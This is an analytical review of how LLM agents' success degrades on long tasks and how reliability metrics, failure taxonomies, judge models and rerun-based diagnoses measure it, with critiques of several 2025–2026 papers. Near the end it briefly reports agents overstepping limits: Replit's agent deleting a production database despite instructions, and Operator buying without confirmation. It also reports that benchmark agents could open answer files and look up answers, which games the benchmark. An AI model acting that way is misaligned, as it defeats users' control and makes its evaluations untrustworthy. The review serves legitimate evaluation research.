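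Khanal and colleagues conclude that success falls faster as tasks get longer than it would if every step had the same independent chance of failing. They treat the third group of tasks as four times as long as the first, which predicts a success rate of 33% for Qwen3 30B (0.758⁴), but it scored 22.2%. The same calculation predicts 74% for DeepSeek V3, which did better, at 84.8%. Tasks in the third group also take people at least six times as long as those in the first, and using six instead of four predicts 19% for Qwen3 30B, which is lower than its actual score.

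They attribute the supposed extra losses to errors that tend to occur together. If one error ruins a task, however, clustering has the opposite effect. For two steps that each fail with probability $\varepsilon$, the chance that both succeed is

$$P(\text{both succeed}) = (1-\varepsilon)^2 + c$$

where $c$ is the covariance between the two failures. A positive $c$ raises the chance of success because the failures are concentrated in fewer runs.

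The paper also recommends splitting long tasks into short ones, because success would then approach the rate for short tasks. But the whole task succeeds only if every part does. Four parts with a 92.9% success rate each give an overall rate of 74%, which is lower than DeepSeek V3's 79.8% on the longest tasks. Splitting a task helps if someone can check each part and repeat the ones that fail.

In an early trial, three models on free accounts used up their daily quotas after the short tasks and before the long ones, which raised their apparent success by up to 15%. Evaluators should report what share of the planned runs finished at each task length.

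### Partial credit

For the graceful degradation score (GDS), the designers split each task into three to six parts and give each part a weight. The weights sum to 1, and the score is the total weight of the parts the agent completes. In one task, an agent has to fix a slow database query. It earns 0.25 for finding the cause, 0.35 for reducing the number of queries, 0.20 for keeping the data intact and 0.20 for passing the tests.

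Since a successful run always scores 1, the average credit in failed runs follows from the average score and the success rate $p$:

$$\text{credit in failed runs} = \frac{\text{GDS}-p}{1-p}$$

Across the ten models, this is between 0.1 and 0.2 at every task length, so most failed runs accomplished little. DeepSeek V3 did better, with about 0.56 in the third group of tasks and 0.28 in the longest. The share of GLM-4.5 Air's runs that ended before completing the first part rose from 1% on the shortest tasks to 25% on the longest.

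Partial credit is useful if someone can finish the job from where the agent stopped. But an airline's agent might find the right booking, calculate the right refund and then pay the wrong customer. It would earn most of the credit, yet the airline would be worse off than if the agent had done nothing.

### Variance that follows from the average

The variance amplification factor (VAF) is the variance of success on long tasks divided by the variance on short ones. In the reported results, "long" covers the two longer groups and "short" the two shorter ones. When a run can only pass or fail, the variance of the results is $p(1-p)$, so the average success rates should nearly determine the factor:

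$$\text{VAF} \approx \frac{p_{\text{long}}(1-p_{\text{long}})}{p_{\text{short}}(1-p_{\text{short}})}$$

| Model | Success, short | Success, long | Predicted factor | Reported factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.5 Air | 90.7% | 72.7% | 2.35 | 2.37 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 93.3% | 83.2% | 2.24 | 2.49 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 94.4% | 81.8% | 2.82 | 2.48 |
| Qwen3 32B | 72.7% | 48.8% | 1.26 | 1.26 |
| Mistral Nemo | 31.8% | 13.8% | 0.55 | 0.42 |

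For all ten models, the prediction lies within the reported 95% interval. The factor therefore adds little to the two success rates.

Khanal and colleagues found that the strongest models had the highest factors, and they advise choosing models with both a high factor and high success on long tasks. But a model that succeeds 99% of the time at every task length has a factor of 1, while one whose success rate falls from 99% to 90% as tasks get longer has a factor of about 9. Giving weight to the factor would therefore favour the model that does worse on long tasks.

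The factor also doesn't measure how much repeated runs differ. The paper's formal definition uses the variance of success rates between tasks. The agent from the second section that always solves the same six tasks in ten therefore has a variance of 0.24, while the one with a 60% chance on every task has a variance of zero, although its runs are far less consistent. Evaluators can measure consistency on long tasks by calculating pass^3 from the same runs.

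### A meltdown detector that misses loops

By "meltdown", Khanal and colleagues mean a change from coherent work to looping, self-contradiction or made-up tool results. To detect it, they look at an agent's last five tool calls and calculate the entropy of the tools used,

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

where $p_i$ is the share of the five calls that used tool $i$. The onset point is the first step at which $H$ exceeds 1.711 bits and is higher than it was five steps earlier.

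| Tools used in five calls | Entropy (bits) |
|---|---|
| One tool five times | 0 |
| Two tools, three times and twice | 0.97 |
| Three tools, two of them twice | 1.52 |
| Four tools, one of them twice | 1.92 |
| Five different tools | 2.32 |

The threshold therefore requires at least four different tools in five calls. An agent can meet it during ordinary debugging if it lists a folder, reads a file, edits it, runs the tests and reads another file. An agent that repeats one failing command until it runs out of steps has an entropy of zero, so the rule never detects it. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) sorted its own agents' failures into categories and found that the most common, at 15.7%, was repeating earlier steps without progress.

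On the longest tasks, the rule flagged 19% of DeepSeek V3's runs and 13% of MiniMax M2.5's, but no more than 4% of any other model's. These two models also earned the most partial credit. Khanal and colleagues call this a paradox and suggest that strong models try ambitious strategies that sometimes end in repeated calls to the same tool. But repeated calls lower the entropy, so a simpler explanation is that these two models use a wider range of tools.

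Nobody has validated the thresholds. The paper describes a plan to label 50 runs by hand and choose the thresholds that best match the labels, but it leaves the labelling to future work and the results table is blank. The thresholds it uses came from 1,590 runs on short tasks and aren't among the candidates in the plan. The paper also doesn't report whether flagged runs failed more often than others. Its advice to restart an agent from a checkpoint when its run is flagged is therefore untested.

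### Notes did not help

The second scaffold let agents save notes, which the software then added to every prompt. On the two longer groups of tasks, no model earned more partial credit with notes than without. Kimi K2.5's score fell from 0.85 to 0.71 and that of Mistral's 24-billion-parameter model from 0.71 to 0.58, while the other eight models lost between 0 and 0.08.

Khanal and colleagues write in their abstract that memory scaffolds "universally hurt", but in the paper they class the effect on four of the ten models as neutral. They think writing and rereading notes used up steps and context. Their software also limited each run to 120,000 input tokens, including the notes repeated in every prompt. The result is good evidence against this simple kind of memory under a tight budget, but other designs, such as notes that expire or summaries of finished parts, might do better.

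### An error that surfaces later

None of these metrics identifies the mistake that made a run fail. Suppose a customer asks an airline's agent to refund her cancelled flight to Lisbon.

| Step | What the agent does | What it finds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Looks up the customer | Two Lisbon bookings, for 12 May and 21 May |
| 2 | Opens the 21 May booking | A non-refundable ticket |
| 3 | Reads the fare rules | Refunds only if the airline cancels |
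| 4 | Checks the flight's status | On schedule |
| 5 | Decides that no refund is due | – |
| 6 | Denies the request | The customer complains |

The cancelled flight was the one on 12 May. The failure becomes visible at step 6, but the agent chose the wrong booking at step 2. Steps 3 and 4 are reasonable for the booking it had opened. At step 5 the agent could still have noticed that an on-time flight contradicts the customer's message.

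*Evaluating Agentic AI in the Wild* (Pandey, 2026) describes a similar failure in a real system. The first step matched a client to a near-duplicate record, and later steps fetched the wrong profile and applied risk rules to it. Every step passed its own checks, and the operators took several days to notice the error.

### Sorting failures into categories

Researchers often start by sorting failures into a fixed list of categories. Cemri and colleagues published an early list, MAST, in 2025 for systems of several cooperating agents. According to *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026), MAST has 14 kinds of failure and a dataset of more than 1,600 trajectories. *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) quotes shares from a set of just over 200 trajectories: 42% specification problems, 37% misalignment between agents and 21% inadequate checking of results.

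*The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (Wang, Bai et al., 2026) introduces HORIZON, a benchmark for studying how failures change as tasks get longer. The researchers lengthened tasks on websites, operating systems, databases and simulated robot arms by inserting necessary steps or joining several tasks together. GPT-5-mini's success rate with the robot arms fell from 93% on the shortest version to 41%, 26% and 7% on longer ones. The first drop on websites and operating systems may be exaggerated, because the researchers started with tasks GPT-5-mini had solved perfectly in a baseline run, and some of those successes were probably luck.

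A judge model then sorted the failures into seven categories. Of the 3,132 trajectories, 1,995 had failed.

| Category | GPT-5-mini | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Planning error | 64.9% | 46.5% |
| Problem with the environment | not given | 32.5% |
| Misunderstood or unclear instruction | not given | 16.5% |
| Memory limit | 18.3% | 2.2% |
| Forgetting and false assumptions together | 2.5% | 4.4% |

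(The last row is calculated by subtraction from other figures in the paper, and one of the paper's captions names two older models.) Planning errors were the most common category for both models. Wang and colleagues also describe "catastrophic forgetting", in which an agent ignores an instruction still in its context, as a dominant problem, but it accounts for at most 2.5% of one model's failures and 4.4% of the other's. The main text puts memory limits, forgetting and false assumptions at 27.5% of all failures. That can't be right if the shares for the individual models, 20.8% and 6.6%, are correct, because the overall share must lie between them.

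The labels are also uncertain. Two experts labelled 40 failed runs, only 2% of the failures, and agreed with a Cohen's kappa of 0.61 (as with Fleiss' kappa, 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). The judge model and one human annotator agreed at 0.84. This higher agreement may mean that the judge has learned that annotator's habits.

One of the paper's examples shows why people disagree about the cause of a failure. An agent reads that a cancelled order cost $365.42, leaves the page without reporting it and keeps browsing until it reaches the 60-step limit. Wang and colleagues attribute this to accumulated errors, but they attribute a nearly identical run to memory loss. An engineer might add a progress check to fix the first problem and storage to fix the second.

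### The first mistake

In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026) studied 2,518 trajectories from terminal tasks, software engineering and biological data analysis. Annotators looked for the first mistake in each. They counted a step as a mistake only if it was a decision that changed something, was wrong given what the agent knew at the time, and led away from a solution. In the airline example, the first mistake is step 2.

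Two annotators agreed with a kappa of 0.77 on whether a run contained a mistake and 0.73 on where it was. This agreement is higher than for HORIZON's categories, but the annotators saw suggestions from a judge model for at least some of the runs, which may have made their answers more alike.

Two judge models sorted 6,967 mistakes into 78 types in ten families. They agreed moderately on the family (0.66) but poorly on the type (0.30), so results for individual types are unreliable. Faulty actions, such as invalid commands, made up 45% of all mistakes but only 24% of first mistakes, whereas reasoning and planning mistakes made up 35% of all mistakes and 46% of first ones. An engineer who counted every mistake would spend too much time on invalid commands, many of which result from an earlier wrong belief.

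In software engineering, 40% of steps that followed a wrong step were also wrong, compared with 3% of steps that followed a correct one. Errors that cause further errors would produce this pattern, but differences in difficulty between tasks would also produce some of it. Those differences can also make a constant hazard rate look like a falling one.

Many runs don't fit the idea of a single decisive mistake.

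| | First mistake found | No first mistake found |
|---|---|---|
| Task solved | 343 | 808 |
| Task failed | 779 | 588 |

The annotators found no first mistake in 43% of the failed runs, and Rahman and colleagues think these runs went wrong gradually. There were also 343 runs that succeeded despite a first mistake.

Rahman and colleagues conclude that long runs fail because agents rarely catch and reverse their first mistake. But noticing a mistake made almost no difference to whether agents recovered. After a mistake, software engineering agents solved the task 76% of the time whether or not they had noticed it, while agents on terminal tasks succeeded 18% of the time if they had noticed and 16% if they hadn't. The researchers attribute the gap between the two domains to feedback, since a coding agent can see from failing tests what is still wrong.

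### Can a judge model find the mistake?

Reading long trajectories is slow, so researchers have tried to automate it. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced the Who&When dataset. *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (2026) describes the dataset as 184 failed runs by teams of agents based on GPT-4o. The best of three methods identified the responsible agent in 53.5% of runs but the decisive step in only 14.2%.

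Some of that low score came from the labels. In *DoVer*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) reviewed 29 of the cases and considered the labelled step uncertain in 14. In nine of these, the run contained several attempts, each with its own mistake, and in seven the reviewers found no clear error at the labelled step. GPT-5 matched the label in 53% of the clear cases but 7% of the uncertain ones. The samples are small, and the reviewers had compared the labels with models' answers, which may have influenced which cases they called uncertain.

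Rahman and colleagues tested six newer models on a harder set of 1,423 trajectories. The table shows how often three of the models found the first mistake in the failed runs.

| Judge model | Software, exact step | Software, within 3 steps | Terminal, exact step | Terminal, within 3 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 26.8% | 45.8% | 29.9% | 53.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 21.9% | 48.7% | 32.3% | 53.5% |
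| Claude Opus 4.6 | 7.2% | 17.3% | 24.6% | 41.9% |

An engineer could still save time with a judge that lands within three steps half the time, since the runs averaged about 30 steps.

The paper describes deciding whether a run failed at all as a much easier task, with F1 scores of up to 69.9% for software and 88.2% for terminal tasks. But the judges did only slightly better, if at all, than a program that calls every run a failure. That program would score 85.7% on terminal tasks, where 541 of the 721 runs had failed, and 67.5% on software, where 306 of 600 had failed. Five of the six judges scored lower than that on software.

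### Changing a step and rerunning

In Who&When, a decisive error is a step at which correcting the agent's action would have made the failed run succeed. But the annotators only read the logs, so their labels are predictions about runs that never happened. To test a label, an engineer has to restore the agent and its environment to their state before the step, change the step and let the agent continue. *CausalFlow* (2026) and several other recent methods do this.

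One rerun isn't enough, because an agent may succeed the second time by chance. The engineer needs a control in which the agent continues from the same point with no change. The effect of changing step $t$ is then

$$\text{effect}_t = P(\text{success}\mid \text{step } t \text{ changed}) - P(\text{success}\mid \text{rerun from step } t \text{ unchanged})$$

Suppose the airline reruns the failed refund request 20 times in each of four ways.

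| Starting point | Change | Successes |
|---|---|---|
| Step 2 | None | 12 of 20 |
| Step 2 | Opens the 12 May booking | 19 of 20 |
| Step 5 | None | 1 of 20 |
| Step 5 | Compares the flight's status with the request | 17 of 20 |

Opening the right booking raises success by 35 points. Without the control, the engineer might credit the change with all 19 successes, although the agent usually picks the right booking anyway. The check at step 5 raises success by 80 points, because by then the agent is almost certain to fail without help. Both changes repair the run, so no single step "caused" the failure. The airline could make the choice of booking more reliable, add a check before every denial, or do both.

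Sometimes a failed run can be fixed only by changing two steps together, so testing each step alone shows no effect. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) handles this by calculating Shapley values, which average each step's effect over different combinations of changed steps. In an artificial example with two interacting errors, the method gave the errors 0.44 and 0.45 of the credit and a harmless third step almost none. Its published tests use simulated runs with known causes, so they don't show how well it works on real agents.

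### Does the diagnosis help?

Ma and colleagues tested diagnoses on real agents with their DoVer system. A model reads a failed run, proposes a diagnosis for each attempt and rewrites the plan or an instruction at the suspected point of failure. The agents then continue from there three times. A diagnosis counts as validated if at least two reruns succeed, and as refuted if the agents follow the change in at least two reruns but make little progress.

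| Tasks | Validated | Partly validated | Refuted | Inconclusive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AssistantBench (web tasks) | 15.3% | 4.2% | 13.9% | 66.7% |
| GAIA questions from Who&When | 16.2% | 5.1% | 21.2% | 57.6% |
| Easier GAIA questions | 34.9% | 12.7% | 23.8% | 28.6% |

The main results include no reruns without a change, so some of the validated guesses may be wrong. If an unchanged rerun would succeed 30% of the time, at least two of three reruns would succeed in 22% of cases even if the change had no effect.

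The missing control matters most for the paper's best result, a 49% success rate when the system reran failed maths problems. The agents had originally solved 91% of the 2,400 problems. Simply trying again would have fixed about 91% of the failures if every problem had been equally hard, and none if the agents had always failed the same problems. The true retry rate is somewhere in between, so the 49% could be a large improvement or no improvement.

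Rahman and colleagues also report a gain, but they chose between finished runs instead of repairing failed ones. They trained Scout, a four-billion-parameter model, to label each step of a trajectory as correct or incorrect. For each task, they then kept whichever of several runs Scout rated most likely to be correct. Compared with single runs by Claude Opus 4.6, this raised success from 81.8% to 90.2% on Terminal-Bench 2.0 and from 75.6% to 78.0% on SWE-bench Verified.

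The first gain amounts to seven or eight of 89 tasks. On SWE-bench Verified, the best single agent, Gemini 3.5 Flash, reached 76.8% in single runs, so the advantage over it was 1.2 points, less than the usual variation between runs on that benchmark. The experiment also used only Scout's overall rating of each run, not the location of the mistake, so it doesn't show that finding the faulty step makes an agent more reliable.

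The clearest benefit came from DoVer's inconclusive cases, in which the agents often couldn't carry out the new instruction. Ma and colleagues read these runs and found that the web-browsing agent had no tool for jumping to the bottom of a page and couldn't read PDF files. After they fixed both problems, DoVer's changes solved three cases that had been inconclusive.

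## Combining measurements into a reliability profile

An airline that wants its refund agent to work unsupervised has to consider several kinds of failure together. Rabanser and colleagues combine twelve metrics into a profile with four parts, all drawn from the engineering of aircraft, nuclear reactors, cars and industrial plants. Flight software has to respond the same way every time (consistency). Aviation regulators require sensor tests in extreme temperatures and turbulence (robustness). Nuclear engineers model thousands of ways a reactor can fail and estimate how likely each one is (predictability). Aviation aims for no more than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours (safety).

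| Part | Metric | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | Whether repeated runs all succeed or all fail |
| | Action mix | Whether runs use each tool equally often |
| | Action order | Whether runs take the same steps in the same order |
| | Resources | How much cost, time and number of calls vary |
| Robustness | Faults | Accuracy kept when tools fail |
| | Environment | Accuracy kept when data formats change |
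| | Prompts | Accuracy kept when the request is reworded |
| Predictability | Calibration | Whether confidence matches the success rate |
| | Discrimination | Whether confidence is higher on successes |
| | Brier score | How close confidence is to each outcome |
| Safety | Compliance | Share of runs that break no rule |
| | Harm severity | How mild the violations are |

Every score runs from 0 to 1, and higher is better. For outcome consistency, the evaluator runs each task several times and calculates its success rate $\hat p$. Then

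$$C_{\text{out}} = \text{average of }(2\hat p-1)^2\text{ over all tasks}$$

A task scores 1 if its runs all succeed or all fail, and 0 if half succeed. If the scores are calculated from true success rates, agent A from the second section, which always solves the same six tasks in ten, scores 1. Agent B, which has a 60% chance of solving each task, scores 0.04.

Suppose an agent looks up a booking, checks the fare rules and pays a refund in one run, but in another checks the rules first, then looks up the booking and pays the refund. The two runs contain the same actions, so their action mix scores 1. Turning one three-step sequence into the other takes two edits, so their action order scores 0.33. Resource consistency is $e^{-v}$, where $v$ is the average ratio of standard deviation to mean across cost, time and other resources.

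Each robustness metric is a ratio of two accuracies, capped at 1:

$$R = \min\left(\frac{\text{accuracy with the disturbance}}{\text{accuracy without it}},\,1\right)$$

The overall score is the plain average of consistency, predictability and robustness. Consistency gives equal weight to outcomes, actions and resources. Predictability is the Brier score alone, and robustness is the average of its three ratios.

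### Calibration, discrimination and the Brier score

After each run, the agent states how confident it is that it succeeded. To measure calibration, the evaluator sorts the runs into ten groups by stated confidence and compares each group's average confidence with its success rate. The score is 1 minus the average gap, weighted by group size. Discrimination is the probability that a random successful run has a higher stated confidence than a random failed one, with ties counting half, so 0.5 is chance. If $c_i$ is the confidence on run $i$ and $y_i$ is 1 for success and 0 for failure, the Brier score in this profile is

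$$P_{\text{Brier}} = 1-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(c_i-y_i)^2$$

(Most other authors use the subtracted term alone, so that lower is better.) Suppose an airline's agent handles ten requests and gets seven right.

| Stated confidence | Calibration | Discrimination | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% every time | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.79 |
| 90% every time | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| 90% when right, 20% when wrong | 0.87 | 1.00 | 0.98 |

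An agent that states 70% every time is perfectly calibrated, but the airline can't use its confidence to choose which three decisions to check. The last agent is less well calibrated but far more useful, since the airline can send every low-confidence decision to its staff. The Brier score ranks the last agent first because the score depends on both calibration and how well confidence separates correct decisions from incorrect ones.

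### Why safety is not in the total

A judge model, GPT-4o, reads each run and looks for broken rules, such as refunding the wrong amount or skipping an identity check. It also rates severity, which the researchers convert to weights of 0.25, 0.5 or 1. The safety score is

$$R_{\text{safety}} = 1-P(\text{violation})\times\text{average severity of violations}$$

Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of the overall reliability score because an average can hide rare disasters. An agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes catastrophic harm the other 1% could still have an excellent score.

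But the safety score is also an average, so it hides the same thing. That agent scores 0.99, the same as an agent that commits a minor violation in 4% of runs. An airline therefore needs the number of violations at each level of severity as well as the score.

### Fifteen models on two benchmarks

The latest version of the study covers 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026. It doesn't include Claude Opus 4.8 or later models. The agents attempted 165 tasks from GAIA, a benchmark of questions that require web browsing, using files and multi-step reasoning, and 26 airline tasks from τ-bench. The protocol calls for five runs of every task, five rewordings written by GPT-4o, injected tool failures and altered data formats, such as "2:00 PM" instead of "14:00:00".

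Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the study's online dashboard, gives averages over the two benchmarks. The table shows seven of the models.

| Model | Accuracy | Consistency | Predictability | Robustness | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 80.0% | 0.77 | 0.81 | 0.97 | 0.85 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 79.1% | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.94 | 0.84 |
| GPT-5.5 | 71.1% | 0.72 | 0.82 | 0.96 | 0.84 |
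| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 62.2% | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.92 | 0.80 |
| GPT-5.2 | 46.7% | 0.70 | 0.74 | 0.85 | 0.76 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 52.8% | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 16.7% | 0.72 | 0.43 | 0.92 | 0.69 |

Consistency has improved least, and Claude 3 Haiku, the oldest model, is about as consistent as GPT-5.5. Agents were better at repeating their mix of actions than the order of those actions, which Rabanser and colleagues attribute to unstable planning. Some of this gap comes from how the two measures are related, because any two runs that take the same actions in the same order also have the same mix. Costs varied more on GAIA than on τ-bench, and more on GAIA's harder questions than on its easier ones.

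Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that this is because larger models know more ways to solve a task. The way consistency is measured may be another reason. According to Princeton's *Methodology*, the action metrics compare only successful runs, so a weak model's score comes mostly from the easy tasks that it solved at least twice.

Most models scored close to 1 for robustness to faults and changed formats, but prompt robustness varied more. On GAIA, rewording the prompts cut Gemini 2.5 Flash's accuracy by about 31%. The rewordings imitate hurried users, with typos and abbreviations, and may not all be equivalent to the originals. In one example, the original question is about the population of the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower is, but the rewording names Paris, which removes a step.

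Newer models were better calibrated, but they didn't always discriminate better. On τ-bench, discrimination rose from 0.57 for Princeton's GPT-5.2 entry to 0.72 for its GPT-5.5 entry. Gemini 3.5 Flash, at 0.52, was barely above chance. On GAIA, discrimination stayed flat or got worse.

Safety improved most clearly. On τ-bench, Claude 3 Haiku broke a rule in 64% of runs and GPT-5.5 did so in 6%. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common violations. The severity scores for the newest models are very uncertain because they are based on so few violations.

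### Most injected faults never reached the agent

The high fault scores are weaker evidence than they look. The test software intercepts each tool call and triggers a fault, such as a timeout or a server error, with a probability of 20%. The paper describes the agent as retrying, but in its published pseudocode the software retries by itself, up to three times, with success probabilities of 30%, 50% and 70%. The agent sees a fault only if all three retries fail:

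$$0.20\times0.70\times0.50\times0.30 = 2.1\%$$

An agent that makes ten calls would therefore encounter at least one fault in only about 19% of runs. This setup tests the retry software more than the agent. But in Claw-Eval, random service failures made some agents much less consistent.

GPT-5.2 is an exception, with a fault score of 0.62 on GAIA. The fault rate seems too low to explain a 38% loss of accuracy unless the model made very many calls per run.

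### Are the metrics independent of accuracy?

Rabanser and colleagues describe their metrics as independent of accuracy. Outcome consistency isn't, because the average of a square is never less than the square of the average. If $\mu$ is accuracy, then

$$C_{\text{out}} \ge (2\mu-1)^2$$

| Accuracy | Lowest possible outcome consistency |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0 |
| 80% | 0.36 |
| 95% | 0.81 |
| 99% | 0.96 |

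An agent with 95% accuracy thus scores at least 0.81 for outcome consistency, even if its failures are completely unpredictable. Very low accuracy also raises the score. On GAIA, Princeton's *Benchmark* page lists Claude 3 Haiku with only 12.9% of answers right, but its outcome consistency of 0.84 ties for the best of any model because it was consistently wrong.

The Brier score depends on accuracy in a different way. An agent that always states 100% confidence has a Brier score equal to its accuracy. One that always states 90% would score 0.35 at Haiku's τ-bench accuracy of 20.5% and 0.83 at GPT-5.5's accuracy of 79.5%. The measured scores were close to these, at 0.38 for Haiku (from Princeton's *Claude 3 Haiku* page) and 0.84 for GPT-5.5. Much of the apparent gain in predictability could therefore come from newer models being right more often while staying just as confident.

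This isn't inevitable, since a weak agent could score well by stating accurately low confidence. If Haiku had stated 20% every time, it would have scored 0.84, the same as GPT-5.5. A program that stated 80% for every task would also have scored slightly higher than Gemini 3.5 Flash did on τ-bench.

Across the 15 models on the dashboard, accuracy has a correlation of 0.93 with the Brier score, 0.43 with outcome consistency and 0.31 with robustness. Its correlation with the overall score is 0.92, or 0.76 on GAIA alone. An early review on PREreview recommended this kind of analysis, because a total score counts the same property twice if its parts are correlated. The correlations don't prove that higher accuracy causes the other scores to improve, since developers may improve several things at once. But the Brier score accounts for more than three quarters of the gap in overall score between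 the first and last models, so the ranking depends largely on the part most closely correlated with accuracy.

The overall score can rank models differently from accuracy. On GAIA, one model with an accuracy of 25.7% had an overall score of 0.82, the same as Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had an accuracy of 76.2%. An airline using the first model would have to check most of its work, so the overall score is meaningful only alongside accuracy.

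The dependence on accuracy also complicates the study's main conclusion, that reliability has improved much more slowly than accuracy. The two scales have different starting points, because even a very weak agent scores highly for robustness and for failing consistently. From Claude 3 Haiku to the top-ranked model, accuracy rose from 17% to 75%, while the overall reliability score rose only from 0.69 to 0.87. But the error rate fell by 70%, and the gap between the reliability score and a perfect 1 fell by 58%. Reliability still improved more slowly on this measure, but the difference is much smaller than in the raw scores.

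### Small samples and capped ratios

Few runs make agents look more consistent than they are. If a task has a true success rate $p$ and the evaluator runs it $K$ times, its average score is

$$(2p-1)^2+\frac{4p(1-p)}{K}$$

A task that the agent solves half the time should score 0, but with five runs it scores 0.2 on average. With three runs it scores 0.33. This matters because the dashboard's τ-bench figures fit three runs per task instead of the stated five. GPT-5.5's accuracy of 79.5%, for instance, is 62 successes out of 78 (26 tasks run three times), and no whole number out of 130 gives the same percentage. The evaluator can remove the bias by calculating

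$$\frac{K\,C_{\text{out}}-1}{K-1}$$

With three runs, this lowers GPT-5.5's outcome consistency on τ-bench from 0.83 to 0.74 and Claude 3 Haiku's from 0.76 to 0.64.

An earlier formula had the opposite fault, because it gave zero to every task whose runs didn't all agree. An agent that succeeded four times in five therefore scored the same as one that succeeded half the time. Four readers reported the mistake and the researchers corrected it. *New Paper*, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan's post about the first version, reports an outcome consistency range of 30% to 75%, which comes from the old formula.

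The cap on the robustness ratios biases scores downward. Suppose rewording has no real effect, but chance makes measured accuracy 10% higher in half of the tests and 10% lower in the other half. The uncapped ratios are 1.1 and 0.9, which average 1. The cap reduces each 1.1 to 1, so the average falls to 0.95. A score slightly below 1 may therefore be noise, especially for a weak model on 26 tasks, where a few successes change the ratio a lot. The same loss in percentage points also lowers the ratio more when accuracy starts low. A fall from 10% to 8% scores 0.80, while a fall from 90% to 88% scores 0.98.

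### Confidence after the fact

The agents state their confidence after finishing a task, when they can see the whole conversation. An airline can use these confidence scores to select decisions for review, but not to stop a refund the agent has already paid. To decide which requests to hand to staff from the start, the airline would need the agent to state its confidence before acting, and that estimate may be much less accurate.

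The instructions also ask the agent to consider whether it met any errors. If its reply contains no usable number, the software estimates confidence from the error count. The PREreview author objected that models' self-reported confidence is often poorly calibrated and depends on how the question is worded. Rabanser and colleagues reply that commercial services usually hide the internal signals that other methods need, and that judge models add cost and delay. Asking the agent is therefore a realistic test of what most customers can do, though the results may change with the wording.

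### When the answer key is wrong

In 2025, Cuadron and colleagues found errors in 24 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks, including wrong answers and ambiguous instructions. Removing these tasks improved predictability for almost every agent, because agents no longer looked overconfident when they were right and the answer key was wrong. The figures below are for GPT-5.2 at its highest reasoning setting. Those for the full set come from Princeton's *GPT-5.2 (xhigh)* page, and those for the clean set come from Princeton's page for that set.

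| Measure | All 50 tasks | 26 clean tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 51.6% | 67.7% |
| Calibration | 0.68 | 0.81 |
| Discrimination | 0.62 | 0.75 |
| Brier score | 0.65 | 0.78 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro's calibration rose from 0.56 to 0.77, according to Princeton's *Provider* page for Google. Consistency and robustness didn't improve reliably. If a task's answer key is wrong, an agent can fail the task in every run and be scored as perfectly consistent.

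The researchers also found problems with GAIA before the latest results, and fixed them all. A missing software component made the agent fail every task with an Excel spreadsheet. Agents could also open a file containing the correct answers, infer the benchmark's name from file paths and look up answers on public websites, so an agent could appear reliable because it had found the answers.

### Will capable models become reliable anyway?

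Rabanser and colleagues think greater accuracy would make a separate reliability score unnecessary only for an agent that never fails. They estimate that high-stakes autonomous work would need an accuracy of 99.9% to 99.999% before the nature of the remaining errors stopped mattering, and they doubt that agents based on language models are on course to reach that level. They also expect each tenfold cut in unreliability to be as hard as the last, so they reject a straight-line projection that would put agents at 100% reliability in about three years.

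The formulas show that the objection is largely right about the scores. At 99% accuracy, outcome consistency is at least 0.96, and an agent that is always certain has a Brier score of 0.99. Only robustness could still be low, because accuracy under normal conditions doesn't limit how far accuracy can fall under a disturbance. But an agent with high scores can still fail too often. At 99% accuracy, an airline with 10,000 requests a day would still have 100 errors a day, and it matters a great deal whether its staff can predict where they will occur. The case for measuring reliability separately from accuracy is therefore stronger than the case for using these particular scores.

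Another objection is that consistency isn't always desirable. A writing assistant that produces the same story every time is consistent but nearly useless, and an agent that tries different routes may get past an obstacle that stops a rigid one. Rabanser and colleagues answer that users can change the weights or leave out a metric. They also distinguish tools whose output a person reviews from agents that act alone. An agent that fails unpredictably on 10% of tasks may work well as an assistant but be unacceptable without supervision.

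This flexibility makes the total less useful for comparing agents, because different weights can produce different rankings. The PREreview author asked for guidance on choosing weights, for example based on whether an agent's actions can be undone. A company that knows its own risks would do better to set a minimum for each metric it cares about than to rely on the total.

### Would the profile have predicted real failures?

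Rabanser and colleagues match their metrics to three incidents. Replit's coding agent deleted a production database despite instructions not to, OpenAI's Operator bought something without the user's confirmation, and a New York City chatbot gave businesses illegal advice. They conclude that testing with these metrics could have identified the weakness behind each incident before release.

The comparison shows that the metrics cover kinds of failure that happen in practice. It doesn't show that they would have predicted these incidents, because the researchers chose the relevant metrics afterwards and report no tests of the three systems. It also doesn't show how many systems with equally poor scores caused no trouble.

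A test can also miss a rare failure. If an agent deletes a database once in 1,000 runs, 130 runs have only a 12% chance of including a deletion. Consistency measurements can miss an error that occurs every time. The paper discusses Air Canada's chatbot, which wrongly told a customer that he could claim a bereavement discount after travelling. A tribunal made the airline pay damages. If the chatbot had given every customer the same wrong answer, its outcome consistency would have been perfect. A calibration test could have revealed general overconfidence, but it would have caught this error only if it included a question about that policy.

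A profile carries over imperfectly even between the two benchmarks. GPT-5.5 ranked second of the 15 models by overall score on τ-bench (0.89) but only about eighth on GAIA (0.79), according to Princeton's *Agent* page. The study also used only one scaffold per benchmark, and a different scaffold could change the results.

In a submission to the US standards agency NIST, Princeton's technology policy centre (CITP) called the findings preliminary and "directionally consistent" with reports from the field. To go further, researchers would have to score several agents before deployment, measure how often each one fails in use, and check whether the profile predicts those failure rates better than accuracy alone does.

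## Software for running, recording and repeating the tests

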